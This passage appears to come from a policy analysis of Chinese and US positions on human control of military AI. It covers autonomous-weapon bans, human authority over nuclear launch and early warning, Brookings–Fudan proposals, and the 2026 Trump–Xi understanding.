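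There is also a practical case for a narrow ban like China's, because the major powers might sign it. The United States, Russia and China all have an interest in autonomous weapons, and under the consensus rule a treaty needs the agreement of all three. In 2023, 14 states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a wider ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. It would have covered a loitering munition that regularly mistook weather radars for military ones, but it was not adopted.

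It is less clear whether China wants them to sign soon. It supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which, according to the Lieber Institute article, means after governments have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution calling for the group to finish its work on the elements of a treaty. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. Mako expected little change in China's stance before the existing treaty's review conference in 2026.

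The critics are right that the proposed ban would change almost nothing. The demand for human control could change a good deal, but that depends on what "appropriate" human involvement means, and China hasn't defined it precisely enough for anyone to judge whether a missile battery complies.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

A nuclear launch is the clearest case for human authority. In 2019, Yuan Yun and colleagues wrote that only humans should control mass-casualty weapons. Xi publicly took a similar position in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI.

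The first sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data and the programs that draw up options for a response. It doesn't specify which human must decide, and it doesn't provide for inspections, which would be difficult anyway because neither country would let the other examine its launch procedures.

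Chinese specialists are interested in using AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making in both nuclear and conventional forces, according to Jingdong Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), a policy brief based partly on Chinese military and academic journals. They hope for much the same benefits as in ordinary command.

The same literature also lists many dangers. In warning, scarce or biased data could produce a false assessment, and an enemy could manipulate the system through a cyberattack. In command, AI could shorten the time for a decision and so encourage a pre-emptive strike. Neither side could easily tell what the other's AI decisions were based on, which would make a crisis harder to calm. Chinese analysts also follow foreign work on more autonomous missile launchers and on nuclear weapons that could strike with less human direction. Jingdong Yuan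 names three factors that could influence nuclear use: the degree of human control, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI shifts the balance between attack and defence.

Some of this worry is about American AI rather than Chinese AI. Better sensors and software might let the United States find China's launchers on land and at sea, and better missile defences might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. China would then have reason to speed up its own warning and response, even if its leaders thought this was dangerous.

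### Does the warning already make the decision?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be certain. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If a program had done his job and passed the alarm upward as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, and human control in the sense of the 2024 statement would have been intact.

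Suppose a warning program detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the nights without one. On a tense night when the true chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

About ten alarms in eleven would be false. A leader who had heard only that the program was "99 per cent accurate" would probably believe that nearly every alarm was real, and would have minutes to discover the mistake. The leader would still make the decision, but the program's alarm and the way someone had described its accuracy would heavily influence it.

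AI could also give that leader more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection takes six, human analysis takes eight and sending out the launch order takes six, the leader has ten minutes. A program that cut the analysis to one minute would leave 17, enough to wait for a second radar reading or telephone the other capital, though leaders might not use the extra time that way.

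How much this matters for China depends on when its leaders would launch. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Under that plan, its leaders don't have to trust a warning program. But the US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is preparing the ability to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Leaders would then base their decision mainly on the warning, so a rule about human control would need to cover both the warning and the decision.

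So AI in the warning system shapes the decision, though it doesn't have to determine it. A useful rule would require at least two independent sources for any alarm and a person as free to doubt it as Petrov was, but the 2024 statement requires neither.

A promise that humans will decide on nuclear launch may still be a good place to start. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It suggests that governments might find agreement easier on AI in the nuclear domain than on other AI or nuclear questions. One reason is that a promise about who decides does not require either side to give up warheads. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that after three-way talks on nuclear weapons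 with China, Donald Trump said how hard it was to get anyone with 4,000 warheads to give up half.

### Proposals from Brookings and Fudan

In September 2026, the American think tank Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains proposals by Melanie Sisson, a Brookings senior fellow, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They give an American and a Chinese perspective, so their ideas overlap but are not a single agreed text.

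According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to bar AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. Restricting attacks on nuclear command systems goes further than the 2024 statement because such an attack could lead to a nuclear decision.

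The proposed red line would also limit machine authority over network defence, which was one of Yuan Yun and colleagues' three best cases for such authority. Jiang describes a defensive program that responds automatically to suspicious activity, and an opponent who takes the response for an attack and retaliates. If the suspicious activity came from a computer connected to nuclear command, an automatic counter-attack would cross the red line. The PLA could keep fast, automatic defence inside its own networks and still require a person to approve any action that reached into someone else's.

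Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the term for different amounts of machine autonomy. Within the PLA, "human-led" can also mean different amounts of autonomy.

Chinese officials may not answer his proposed hotline for AI incidents quickly enough. In February 2023, they didn't answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. For incidents that unfold at machine speed, the hotline would need an officer in Beijing with permission to say "that was an accident" within minutes. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

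### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the next round is planned for November.

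Human control was on the American agenda. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was speaking about advanced AI in general and also mentioned testing models before release. United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November, but there is no confirmation that they met that day. It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue has dealt with military command.

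Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

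The two rules differ greatly. A ship's system that automatically fires on an incoming missile breaks the first rule, unless the officer who switched it on counts as involved. It complies with the second because firing one interceptor isn't a major operation. The second rule would also let a machine choose every target in a war that a human had started.

Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, is more general. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on guardrails for AI, at least minimal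 ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which cites Reuters.

Bessent may well be describing a real exchange. Leaders often agree on things that their officials leave out of a public summary, and Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear use. But United Daily News lists no defence minister or general on either side of the meeting, only officials from foreign affairs, trade, finance and the leaders' own staffs. If the list is complete, which it may not be, the people who would have to turn the idea into orders did not attend.

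### How the wordings compare

| Text | What a human must do | What a machine may still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan Yun and colleagues, 2019 | Decide on war, mass-casualty weapons and sensitive tactical actions | Choose targets and authorise most fast attacks | Signed newspaper article |
| China's UN position | Keep control of the weapon and be able to suspend it | Choose and attack targets under supervision | Negotiating position |
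| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warn, analyse and propose | Political statement |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent | Be involved in "any" military decision, or only in major operations | Depends on the version | Spoken account |

The military and diplomatic texts agree most closely on the highest level of command. All are compatible with a human deciding on nuclear use, and none gives a machine the authority to start a war.

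China's positions fit the division less well at the tactical level, though both could be described as "human control". China's proposed ban is looser than Yuan Yun's scheme, because it would allow a supervised machine to attack in the politically sensitive cases that the scheme returns to a commander. But China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than the scheme. The scheme gives a missile battery command authority and, in Iida's summary, doesn't require that anyone be able to stop it.

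Not all Chinese officials describe AI as an assistant. The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He was citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, so he was describing other armies. Still, a key role for AI doesn't fit easily with "human-led, machine-assisted" decision-making.

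Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The diplomatic texts set such a limit only for nuclear use. They contain no rule for a campaign commander with ten minutes to accept or reject a program's target list, unless that list counts as a "major military operation".

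None of these wordings binds that commander by itself. But China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid disproportionate attacks, with or without AI, though it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The protocol also requires China to review new weapons, but China publishes little about these reviews.

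As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi could supply the missing rule himself by ordering the Rocket Force to keep a promise he made to a foreign president. Officers would have to obey regardless of what PLA Daily had printed. No such order is public. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, so the US government has no agreed way to find out whether Xi has issued such an order.
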